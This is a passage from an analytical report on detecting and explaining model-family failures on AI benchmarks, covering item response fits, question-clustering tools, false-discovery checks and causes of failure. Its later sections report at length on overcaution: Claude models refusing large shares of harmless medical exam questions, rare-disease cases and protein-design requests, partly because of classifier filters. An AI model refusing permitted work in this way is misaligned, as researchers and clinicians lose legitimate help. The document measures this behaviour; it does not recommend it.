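Even 128 abilities may not have removed every difference in skill. In five of the ten fits, the best predictions came from the largest number of abilities the data allowed, so there may have been more structure to find. The researchers also tried to pair each low-DIF question with one that drew on nearly the same abilities. With a tolerance of half a unit of log-odds, they found matches for 31% of the low-DIF set by scoring weight on WinoGrande and 13% on HellaSwag, but for less than 0.3% on the other three benchmarks. The questions where families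 differ least seem to draw on different abilities from the rest, and nobody yet knows how much of the reordering comes from that difference.

An evaluator can avoid some of this by estimating ability only from questions outside the suspected cluster, and by running the test with one ability and again with several. A gap that appears both times is unlikely to come from crude matching. If the gap disappears with several abilities, someone has to read the questions and decide whether the extra ability is a separate skill that the benchmark includes or just the family's weakness.

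### Small sets of models

Item response models come from exams with thousands of students and perhaps a hundred questions. Benchmarks usually have more questions than models, and the models' abilities often cluster instead of spreading out smoothly. To test how much this matters, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, using question parameters and ability distributions from six real benchmarks, and tried four estimation tools. The classical tools could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable results for individual questions and for rankings when there were few models or their abilities were far from a bell curve.

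HarmBench's matrix, with 81 models and 398 prompts, is the kind of data to worry about, and Stewart and colleagues fitted it with variational inference, one of the faster tools. In their own checks with a single ability, the two-parameter model predicted held-back answers much worse than the Rasch model, with an average penalty for wrong predictions of 0.470 against 0.330. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a gap that large suggests the extra parameters were badly estimated. If the 13 flags rest on those ability estimates, some may be artifacts of the fitting.

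Simpler item response models seem safer for this test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to about 100 language models' answers to the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. On a scale where 1 means that the questions rank in the same order in every language, agreement in the two-parameter model was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Translation also changes the questions, so estimation error doesn't explain all of the disagreement, but a comparison that relies on each question's discrimination still has weaker support than one that relies on difficulty.

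Dhar and colleagues also compare groups without assuming equal ability. They take the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varies least across languages as anchors, use those to put two languages on a common scale, and test every other question for a shift in difficulty. Someone comparing model families could use questions on which the families have agreed in the past as anchors. The choice of anchors is the weak point, because a cluster of family-specific failures among them would distort the scale.

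Zheng and Yang had results for many models, but not for the ones most people now use. The five benchmarks date from 2019 to 2024, and the collection of results dates from 2025. Its five families don't include Claude, GPT or Gemini. The strongest current models answer nearly all of the older questions correctly, which leaves few failures to compare. It is still unknown whether residual family effects are as large among frontier models on harder benchmarks.

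A difference between families will be hard to establish from a single question, because a frontier developer has only a few current models. Suppose three models from one developer all fail a question that 12 equally able models from elsewhere all answer correctly. This is the most extreme result possible with those 15 models, but if the three failures were assigned at random, they would all fall on that developer's models once in 455 times. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the usual correction for testing them all requires a probability below about one in 20,000. More runs would make each model's success rate more precise, but the developer would still have only three models. The evidence has to come from several related questions that the same models fail.

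## Grouping questions into clusters and checking them against chance

After listing the questions that one model family fails unusually often, an evaluator looks for what those questions have in common. The evaluator can group questions by which models answer them correctly and then read them, or group them by content and then look at the results. Either method can produce a convincing cluster by chance, so the evaluator also needs to know how often that would happen.

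### A map of models and questions

Luo and colleagues group questions by results, using a latent space item response model. It is the Rasch model with a distance subtracted:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+\beta_i-\lVert z_m-w_i\rVert$$

Every language model $m$ has a position $z_m$ and every question $i$ has a position $w_i$ on the same two-dimensional map, and the last term is the straight-line distance between them. If a model's ability and a question's easiness add up to 1.5, the chance of a correct answer is 73% at a distance of 0.5 and 18% at a distance of 3. Two models of equal ability can therefore have very different chances of answering the same question correctly, which the Rasch model doesn't allow.

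A program estimates the positions from the right and wrong answers alone. Two questions that lie close together are about equally far from any model, so the same models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on both. A family's cluster would appear as a group of questions far from that family's models and near the other models. A small cluster might not appear, because two dimensions can show only the largest patterns.

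The map covers 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The 250 questions in the Navigation task, which ask whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, fall into two separate groups on the map. Luo and colleagues found that one group contained the 145 questions whose correct answer is "No" and the other contained the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes", even though the map was drawn without using the answer key.

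To see whether other tasks split in the same way, they took each question's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and calculated the share with the same correct answer, $O$. They then shuffled the answers within each task 200 times to get the share expected by chance, $N$. Their measure of grouping by answer is

$$A=\frac{O-N}{1-N}$$

The score is 0 at the chance level and 1 if every neighbour has the same answer. It was 0.96 for yes/no questions, 0.89 for true/false questions and 0.37 for questions with lettered options. So on the yes/no tasks, the questions were separated mainly by which answer was correct. BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma are extreme cases of this pattern, since on Web of Lies each was always right when one answer was correct and always wrong when the other was.

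### How scoring changes the groups

Some of this grouping comes from the evaluator's scoring method. Luo and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,399 questions from four benchmarks, with lettered options. They scored each question twice from the same prompt, once by the probabilities the model gave to the option labels, such as "(B)", and once by the probabilities it gave to the full option texts, such as "bottlenose dolphin".

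Grouping by answer was 0.063 stronger with label scoring on the scale above (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). This excludes the smallest model, which scored near chance; including it raises the difference to 0.091. Printing the labels in the prompt while still scoring the option text had little effect and, if anything, reduced the grouping.

A preference for certain letters can't fully explain the result. When the researchers gave the options new labels but kept their order, models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19% of the time. Each option also kept its position, so some models may have been choosing by position. Label scoring also compares much shorter pieces of text, which could affect the results in other ways.

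Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each model does on questions with each correct answer. This lowered the grouping of yes/no questions from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the term could vary by task. In a separate test on 100 models, the distances still improved predictions of held-back answers after the researchers accounted for task and correct answer, so the map also contains other differences between models.

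The Phi and DeepSeek models' totals differ by 14 questions, but removing this answer effect from the scores moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. It would be a mistake to treat the new ranking as the true one, because in the four-benchmark experiment this kind of adjustment lowered the label-scored ranking's correlation with the text-scored one from 0.98 to 0.88. An evaluator who suspects that a cluster comes from answer preferences will learn more by rescoring its questions in a different way than by correcting the scores statistically.

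### Sorting questions by content

With a map, someone still has to work out what neighbouring questions have in common. Several programs, including *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), start with descriptions instead. In EvalTree, a language model reads each question with its reference solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires. A second program turns the phrases into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar phrases, and uses them to split the questions into smaller and smaller groups, down to single questions. The language model then describes each group, starting with the smallest, using the descriptions of its parts.

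The result is a tree of skills, and an evaluator can calculate a model's accuracy at any point on it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes.

To list a model's weaknesses, the program tests whether the model's accuracy on each group is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. It reports a group only if every subgroup with at least 20 questions is also significantly below the threshold. Otherwise it checks the subgroups, so that a weakness in abstract algebra isn't reported as a weakness in all of algebra.

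The language model writes the descriptions without information about which questions the tested model failed, so the failures can't influence them. But Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of groups they test, so users have to allow for it when they choose the threshold. If a model's true accuracy were exactly at the threshold everywhere, up to ten groups in a tree of 200 would be significant by chance on average, before the rule about subgroups removed some of them. In their checks, accuracy on new questions from the reported groups was generally below the threshold, so the method finds more than noise.

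EvalTree also compares one model with a fixed threshold, so it will report skills that every model finds hard. To find a family-specific failure, an evaluator would have to compare the family's accuracy on each group with that of similar models from elsewhere. (Zeng and colleagues have also used chosen weaknesses to select training data, which is a separate test of the method.)

The descriptions can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one group of requests. The program described the group as ethical communication in sensitive contexts, but many of the requests were toxic, and voters preferred models that complied over models that refused. The group was real, but a developer who relied on its description would have tried to improve the wrong thing.

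*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models directly. For every word in a large collection of text, it records a numerical summary of the context and the probability each model gave the word. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into simpler features, then finds recurring kinds of context. The researchers keep the kinds in which one model predicts words clearly better than the other, and a language model describes them.

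Tjuatja and Neubig compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families whose models predict text about equally well on average. They found more distinct differences between families than between sizes or between base models and chat versions. Some differences appeared at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Llama models, for instance, were better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo models were better at predicting commas and semicolons. To test whether these differences also appear in text the models write, they counted how often eight words or symbols appeared in 500 texts from each of the larger models. The counts for six differed significantly in the predicted direction.

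Punctuation is very different from benchmark questions, and the researchers present the method mainly as a source of hypotheses. But the punctuation result is a good example of families whose nearly equal averages hide persistent differences.

### Sorting answers by kind of error

Wrong answers to a group of questions about tables may come from errors in arithmetic, formatting or reading. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies the wrong answers instead of the questions. A language model compares each wrong answer with the reference answer and, where possible, with other models' correct answers, then labels the first major error. Further passes merge the labels into categories.

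Researchers derived 17 categories of error from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. The categories include faulty logic, miscalculation and leaving out something the question asked for. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors were more technical, such as miscounting or an incomplete answer. A developer who saw only the scores might have spent months improving reasoning without fixing these errors.

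The category labels are somewhat uncertain. A second language model checked them by choosing between the assigned category and another picked at random. It chose the assigned one 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but the test is easy because a random alternative is often plainly wrong.

A category of errors, such as miscalculations, also does not meet the definition of a cluster, because nobody can tell from an unseen question that a model will miscalculate. But it can suggest a cluster. For example, if most of a model family's errors in one subject are miscalculations, the next step is to check whether the failed questions need longer calculations than the other questions in that subject.

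Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) also checks whether questions measure what their benchmark's name implies. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted an item response model with several abilities to 100 models' results on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no labels for what each benchmark measured, and it produced two main dimensions, which correspond to general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a social bias test that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and had almost no correlation with the safety dimension. So if a model family did badly on a group of BBQ questions, bias would be a poor first guess at the reason.

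HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text were also much less closely related to safety than its other requests. This supports the suspicion that, for most of the 13 prompts, the apparent difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came from combining separate abilities into one score.

The fitted model correctly predicted 79% of the answers that Ai2 held back, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark. But its dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included, and two dimensions are far too few to isolate a category like three-lookup questions.

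### Stable effects without a description

Each of these programs will produce a description if asked, even when no good one exists, so Zheng and Yang designed a test that could come out negative. They took 50 questions from each of five benchmarks, all with large residual family effects in both halves of their model owners. They paired each with a question from the same subject and difficulty band that was not among the most family-sensitive in either half.

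Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labelled the 500 questions for ten properties, such as numerical reasoning, factual knowledge, wordplay and negation, without being told which group each question belonged to. Zheng and Yang decided in advance to count a property only if both models' labels showed a significant difference between the groups of at least eight percentage points in the same direction, and that direction held in at least three benchmarks.

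None of the ten properties qualified. The largest difference was in reasoning about space and time, which GPT-5.5 marked 9.6 points less often in the family-sensitive questions. In GPT-5.4's labels the difference was only 0.8 points, and neither result was significant after correction for the number of properties. The two models' labels generally agreed fairly well, so unreliable labelling probably does not explain the null result.

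The test could still have missed some patterns. Each pair came from the same subject or task, so the test could not detect a weakness across a whole subject, although average effects for whole subjects were among the most stable that Zheng and Yang found. The main comparison also pooled all the families. Questions that one family found unusually hard and questions that another found unusually easy both counted as family-sensitive, which would dilute any property peculiar to one family's failures. A follow-up on the 158 questions where the same family did best in both halves also found nothing, though it had less data.

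None of the ten properties concerned the correct answer, even though the correct answer separated the Navigation questions on the map. The answer key or the layout may therefore explain some family effects, and a reader looking for subject matter would miss this. Other effects may result from many small differences in training data rather than from a single property. A developer can still measure such an effect, but can't write new questions of the same kind and so can't establish a cluster.

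### Why a search finds false clusters

An evaluator who gets a null result will be tempted to test more descriptions, but each additional test makes a false cluster more likely. If 100 descriptions are unrelated to each other and to a model's errors, about five will pass a significance test at the 5% level, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. In a set of 80 questions of which a model fails 36%, if each description fits half the questions, the largest of the 100 differences in failure rate will typically be about 30 percentage points by chance alone.

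A program can easily test more than a hundred descriptions. Ten yes/no properties define 1,160 groups if each group can combine up to three of them, present or absent. Using a language model to read the failed questions and propose explanations further raises the risk of chance findings, because the model can try many ideas without recording them and will fit its proposals to the failures it has read.

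Statisticians usually deal with this by making each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so that even one false result is unlikely. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and is designed to limit the share of reported results that are false. It sorts the $L$ tests from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. It then finds the largest rank $r$ at which the p-value is at most $qr/L$, where $q$ is the tolerated share, and counts every test up to that rank as significant. Tjuatja and Neubig found six significant word counts in eight tests. All six pass Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, but only three pass Bonferroni.

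*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives a good example of a false lead. The study tested 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. On half the questions, 20 of the properties were associated with a difference of at least ten percentage points in a model's error rate. The largest difference was 36 points, for documents with many names and similar phrases. Its p-value of 0.008 would look convincing on its own, but it rose to 0.28 after Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 34 tests. On the other half of the questions, the difference shrank to 5 points.

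### JANUS step by step

Repantis and colleagues propose a procedure called JANUS for checking such patterns before anyone reports them. It works as follows.

1. The auditor fixes a list of descriptors, which are yes/no properties of the questions, before looking at the errors. If errors on some questions inspired a descriptor, the auditor has to test it on different questions.
2. The auditor splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each descriptor, a program calculates the lift, which is the error rate on discovery questions with the property minus the error rate on those without it.
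3. The program creates decoys by shuffling a descriptor's yes/no labels among the discovery questions. A decoy has as many "yes" labels as the original, but only chance connects them to the errors.
4. The program compares the sizes of the real lifts and the decoys' lifts, and chooses a threshold above which few of the real ones are likely to be due to chance.
5. The auditor recalculates the lift of each surviving descriptor on the holdout set. A descriptor counts as confirmed if the lift has the same direction as before and is at least ten percentage points, and if there are enough questions with and without the property.

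The threshold in step 4 depends on an estimate of the share of false discoveries. If there are $L$ descriptors and $K$ decoys, and $R(\tau)$ descriptors and $D(\tau)$ decoys have a lift of at least $\tau$ in either direction, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}$$

Suppose there are 40 descriptors and 100 decoys. If eight descriptors and three decoys reach 25 points, we would expect chance to produce 1.2 of the eight, or 15%. If six descriptors and one decoy reach 30 points, the estimate is 0.4 of the six, or about 7%. The program uses the lowest threshold with an estimate of 10% or less, so it would reject 25 points and accept 30.

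### A pattern the researchers had built in

Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on a case where they knew what to expect. They wrote 160 questions, each asking for a renewal code from a document full of linked tables. In half of the questions, one table links the project directly to the code. In the other half, the model has to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 102 of the 160 correctly.

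Its error rate was 65% on the questions with the long chain and 7.5% on the rest. In one typical error, it stopped after the first lookup and gave the vendor's identifier instead of the code. JANUS confirmed this descriptor, with a lift of 67 points on the discovery set and 48 on the holdout set.

It also confirmed five of the other nine descriptors. One went with fewer errors, when the needed rows were near the ends of their tables. The other four each combined the long chain with something else, and they show how a confirmed pattern can still mislead. Long chains in "flattened" tables, written as running text instead of rows, had an error rate of 57.5%, against 29.2% for all other questions. That looks like trouble with flattened tables. But the published rates also allow a comparison among long-chain questions only, with 40 questions in each cell:

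| Second property of a long-chain question | Error rate with it | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question starts from a staff badge, not a project | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Staff with the same or similar names | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Flattened tables | 57.5% | 72.5% |

Among long-chain questions, the model made fewer errors with flattened tables. With 40 questions in a cell, gaps of 15 points could easily be due to chance, so long chains are the only weakness here worth a developer's time. A developer who finds several overlapping patterns should compare each with the broader pattern that contains it.

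JANUS confirmed no descriptors on two public benchmarks. Haiku got 84 of 150 questions right on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on the shorter part of LongBench v2. None of the seven eligible descriptors on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed even the discovery stage. SliceLine, an existing program that searches for groups with high error rates, returned one LongBench v2 group with an error rate of 93%. This is weak evidence of a real pattern because SliceLine found the group by searching combinations of properties.

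### False reports and missed differences

The null results mean little unless JANUS would have detected a real difference. Repantis and colleagues estimated the chance of this by simulating data of the same size as each audit, with one real difference built in. They also measured how often JANUS reports a difference that isn't real, by shuffling the recorded errors among the questions, which removes any real pattern, and running the whole procedure 50,000 times.

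| Audit | Questions | Descriptors | JANUS confirms a false pattern | Benjamini-Hochberg confirms a false pattern | JANUS confirms a real 10-point difference | Difference that JANUS confirms about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 46 to 47 points |

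Both methods in the table used the same holdout check. The power of JANUS, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, is very low at these sizes. In simulations, it confirmed even a 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The simulations assumed that half the questions had each property, and rarer properties would be harder to test. The audits could therefore have missed several moderate weaknesses in Haiku on the public benchmarks.

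A pattern confirmed in an audit of this size also deserves less trust than the word "confirmed" suggests. On the first two benchmarks, JANUS confirmed a real 10-point difference about as often as it confirmed a false pattern. On LongBench v2, it confirmed the real difference much less often than a false pattern. The comparison is rough because the two simulations used different data, but adding questions would clearly help more than adding descriptors.

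The false reports occur because one of the 41 descriptors can, by chance, have a larger lift than all 100 decoys. It then passes, because the estimated share of false discoveries is zero. If no descriptor had any real connection to the errors, and all 141 lifts were independent and equally variable, a descriptor would have the largest lift 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. In the simulations, at least one descriptor passed the discovery stage 23% of the time. Increasing the decoys to 1,000 lowered this to about 10%, and the chance of a false confirmation to 3.7%.

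Decoys offered no clear advantage over standard tests. Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six descriptors as the decoys on the linked tables and, like them, selected none on the public benchmarks. An evaluator with a fixed list of yes/no properties could reasonably use Benjamini-Hochberg instead. The more valuable parts of JANUS are its rules for fixing the list in advance and holding back some questions.

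The holdout rule will miss a real difference of exactly ten points about half the time, however many questions there are, because the estimate will fall below ten. A developer who cares about smaller differences has to choose a lower minimum before looking at the holdout results.

### When the claim is about a family

JANUS tested only Claude Haiku 4.5, so its audit doesn't show whether other Claude models, or models from other developers, share the long-chain failure. To test a claim about a model family $f$, the evaluator can replace each question's error with $q_f(i)-p_f(i)$, the other families' success rate minus the family's own. Comparing the average gap on questions that fit a descriptor with the average gap on the rest then removes difficulty that all the families share. The evaluator still has to match the models on ability.

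Shuffling labels among questions tests only whether a pattern could be an accident of which questions are in the benchmark. To test whether it is an accident of which models were chosen, the evaluator has to keep some models out of the search as well.

| | Models used in the search | Models held out |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions used in the search** | Suggests the pattern | Tests whether other models share it |
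| **Questions held out** | Tests whether it extends to new questions | Tests both |

A claim about both a model family and a kind of question requires the combination in the bottom-right cell of the table. The held-out models should include some from other families, because models that did well on the suspected cluster during the search may have been lucky.

The two sides must also be independent. Zheng and Yang split models by owner, which keeps slightly different versions of one model from counting as separate confirmation. Likewise, reworded versions of one puzzle, or several questions about one passage, should go into the same set, and any shuffling should move them together. Otherwise one odd passage can look like a repeated finding.

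Repeating runs helps when a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a cluster has 20 held-out questions and a model has a 60% chance of answering each one correctly. Its accuracy in a single run has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and averaging ten runs cuts that to 3.5. But if the model always gets 12 of the questions right and always fails the other eight, ten runs give the same result as one, and the uncertainty about new questions of that kind is still about 11 points. Repeatedly splitting the same results into discovery and holdout sets doesn't add evidence either. Repantis and colleagues did so 200 times, and the long-chain descriptor was confirmed every time, but they treat this as a check on whether the result depends on the split, not as 200 confirmations.

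Writing new questions is usually better than relying on held-out ones. If a model fails 30% of the questions in a cluster and 10% of the others, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 10 points with 20 held-out cluster questions and about 3.5 points with 200 new ones.

Describing clusters in advance also helps when each developer has only a few models. With three of 15 models, the most extreme possible result has a one-in-455 probability by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, that is too weak for testing 1,000 separate questions but strong enough for up to 22 clusters. The real evidence is weaker, because models from one developer are not independent. A cleaner test is to write the description and the new questions before the developer's next model comes out, then run them on that model and its rivals.

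## Why one family fails where others succeed

Confirming a cluster shows which questions a family fails, but not why. A zero in the response matrix can mean that the model lacked some knowledge, stopped working too soon, refused, gave its answer in a form the grader rejects, or never received the question. Each cause needs a different fix, and some fixes require no change to the model.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

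| Cause | What the response looks like | Observation that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or skill | A complete answer with a mistake in it | The mistake recurs in new runs, wordings and scoring methods |
| Working habit | Sound work that ends early or takes the wrong route | An instruction to work differently raises the success rate |
| Refusal or filter | A message declining to answer, or nothing | The same model answers when the filter is off or looser |
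| Answer format or scoring | The right answer in a form the grader rejects | Another scoring method accepts it |
| Test software or output limit | An error message, a garbled command or text that breaks off | Other software or a higher limit removes the failure |

Missing knowledge is the first cause most people will think of and the hardest to establish, because an evaluator has to rule out the others. A developer may have trained its models less on some subject, which could explain why Claude's results are weaker in mathematics than in software engineering. If the models succeed once the prompt supplies the relevant fact, they lacked the fact, but if they still fail, they more likely lack the skill to use it.

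Scoring can cause failures even when the model's answer is good. The clearest example is a wrong answer key. Scoring option labels instead of the full option texts can also change which questions a model gets right.

### The 258 questions that Claude Fable 5 missed

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-documented case of a model failing questions that others answer. The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight benchmarks. One was MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They asked each question once and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

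Fable 5 got 79.7% of MedQA right, while the other three models scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. It missed 258 questions, including 215 that all three other models answered correctly. In a response matrix, this would look like a large gap in medical knowledge.

But Fable 5 had refused 222 of the 258. It answered 1,051 questions and got 1,015 (96.6%) right. Since it gave only 36 wrong answers, at least 179 of the 215 misses must have been refusals.

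Fable 5's 96.6% covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while GPT-5's 96.0% covers all 1,273, so the scores do not show that Fable 5 has more medical knowledge. Based on the published counts, GPT-5's score on those 1,051 questions could be anywhere from 95.1% to 99.2%. A fair comparison would score every model on the questions that all of them answered.

The refusals were disproportionately on basic science questions. The published shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the questions from Step 1 of the exam, which covers basic science, and about 3% of the more clinical questions. Basic science was also over-represented among its refusals on a set of specialist questions with images. Refusals explained less on harder benchmarks. On the text questions of MedXpertQA, a specialist exam, only 13% of the questions Fable 5 missed were ones that all three other models got right.

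On RareBench, where a model suggests diagnoses for rare diseases from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The researchers then removed the opening sentence, which described the model as a clinical support system, and reran those 1,115 cases. Fable 5 still refused 1,011. Its first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered. The other models were right in 20.9% to 27.7% of the full set, but the 104 cases may have been easier.

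The type of disease made more difference than the wording. The model refused 99.7% of cases in a collection made up mostly of severe childhood metabolic disorders, but 48.8% in one whose answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. (Okonkwo and colleagues give these as rates for the original wording, but the corresponding counts add up to the rerun's 1,011 refusals.) The diagnosis alone did not determine whether the model refused. Of three Marfan syndrome cases from one collection, it answered two and refused the third.

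### Where the refusals came from

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a filter, a separate program that blocks the question or the answer. Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether Anthropic's filters caused the refusals, because the company had said the filters target dangerous research, and board-exam physiology does not fit that description.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) largely settles this. The company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, using classifiers, which are small AI systems that check requests and outputs. It expected many false alarms and accepted them so it could release the model for other work.

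Anthropic had promised a fallback in which an older model would answer blocked questions, but all 1,945 refusals in the study came back under Fable 5's name. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the fallback was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Testers who used the API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to the model, got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

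This failure came from Fable 5 and its filter, not from the Claude family as a whole. Two of the three comparison models were also Claude models, and they refused at most 0.4% of MedQA. On a question that only Fable 5 refused and the others got right, the three Claude models have a success rate of 67%, far above the 20% limit for a family-specific failure. An evaluator who had tested Fable 5 as the only Claude model could have reported a family weakness in basic medical science, but more training on medicine would not have stopped the refusals.

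### Puzzles that never reached the model

Filters can also block material that has nothing to do with medicine. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. Filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model answered 14, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 on those for working out the hidden facts. With missing answers counted as failures, its average was 0.023, the lowest of all the models.

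| Model | Answered | Blocked by a filter | Lost in transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 585 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 206 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 424 | 176 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 445 | 155 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 443 | 0 | 157 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 550 | 0 | 50 |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same number of missing answers, but a filter blocked Sonnet's, while Kimi's were lost to failed connections, which a tester might fix by sending the puzzles again. A matrix of ones and zeros would show both as the same problem.

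Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 puzzles through the same test software, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 591, so neither the software nor a rule common to all Claude models can explain why filters blocked Opus 5. Presentation also mattered, since the filters blocked Opus 5 on all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but, by subtraction, on only 56 of the 480 written as prose. Eisner does not identify what triggered the filters.

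Eisner's design also helps diagnose failures of skill, because each puzzle appears both with and without a stated question. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 37 percentage points lower when it had to find the question itself, while Grok 4.6 did equally well either way. Some of DeepSeek's failures therefore came from not identifying the task, and practice at solving puzzles with stated questions might not fix those.

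### Is refusing harmless biology a Claude trait?

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests, sending each request five times. The requests come in sets of three that pose the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls.

All four Claude models often refused the harmless requests. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each refused about a third of them, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3%, and none of the other 12 models refused more than 6%.

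Across all three levels of risk, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Claude models as for the others, with task and risk held constant. This estimate is rough because so few models were tested, and its 95% interval is about 6 to 78. The Claude models tested therefore shared a tendency to refuse, though other models refused too.

The Claude models answered 56% of the harmless requests, so these requests as a whole do not meet the definition of a family-specific failure, even if any answer counts as a success. Two kinds of task might meet it. The Claude models refused harmless enzyme-design requests 83.6% of the time and always refused harmless requests to make a protein more stable, although there were only eight requests of the first kind and three of the second. Other companies' models refused 12.9% of all the harmless requests.

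Weidener and colleagues think that much of the difference comes from how requests reach the model, including any filters, rather than from the model itself. Of the Claude refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy, which suggests that they were drawn from a few standard messages. In a smaller test, they varied the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a request. Refusal rates for two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those for three other companies' models changed by 27 to 87. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce such stability, but the Claude models were already refusing most requests, so their rates had less room to rise.

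The trait, as far as there is one, concerns practical work close to dangerous topics, so "harmless biology" is also too broad a description. Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless protein-design requests but only 0.2% of MedQA questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and includes 144 prompts that every model should answer. Almost every model answered almost all of them, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. The wrongly refused prompts were mostly close to dangerous topics.

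### One model under several scoring rules

Independent testers of Fable 5 had to decide what a refused question was worth. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects their choices.

| Tester | Treatment of refused questions | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 | First on its index of ten tests |
| Vals AI | Published one score with fallback answers and one with refusals as failures | 93.18% or 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
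| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone | 22.8% alone, 22.0% on all tasks |
| ARC Prize | Did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days | None |

On GPQA Diamond, the rule change dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had supplied the right answer to more than a third of the questions behind the higher score. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone reading only the index would have missed the problem.

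Scores that include fallback answers measure what a customer gets from the whole service, and scores that count refusals as failures measure what a customer gets without the fallback. Accuracy on answered questions alone is the most useful score for finding a cause, because it keeps refusals out of the estimate of skill. It is also the easiest to inflate, since a model that answered only the 100 safest questions out of 1,000 might score 99%. Reports that use it therefore have to give the refusal rate as well.

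Fable 5's result on Agents' Last Exam also shows why models should be compared on the same tasks. On the tasks it completed alone, Fable 5 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.5 (23.8%) and seven above Opus 4.8 (15.8%). Attributing those results to Opus 4.8 would have been wrong.

Even a developer's own table can score different benchmarks by different rules. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a blocked task counts as zero on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but on most of the other benchmarks an Opus model completes the blocked tasks. The gaps between Fable and its rivals in that table therefore do not all measure the same thing.

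### Whether later releases refuse less

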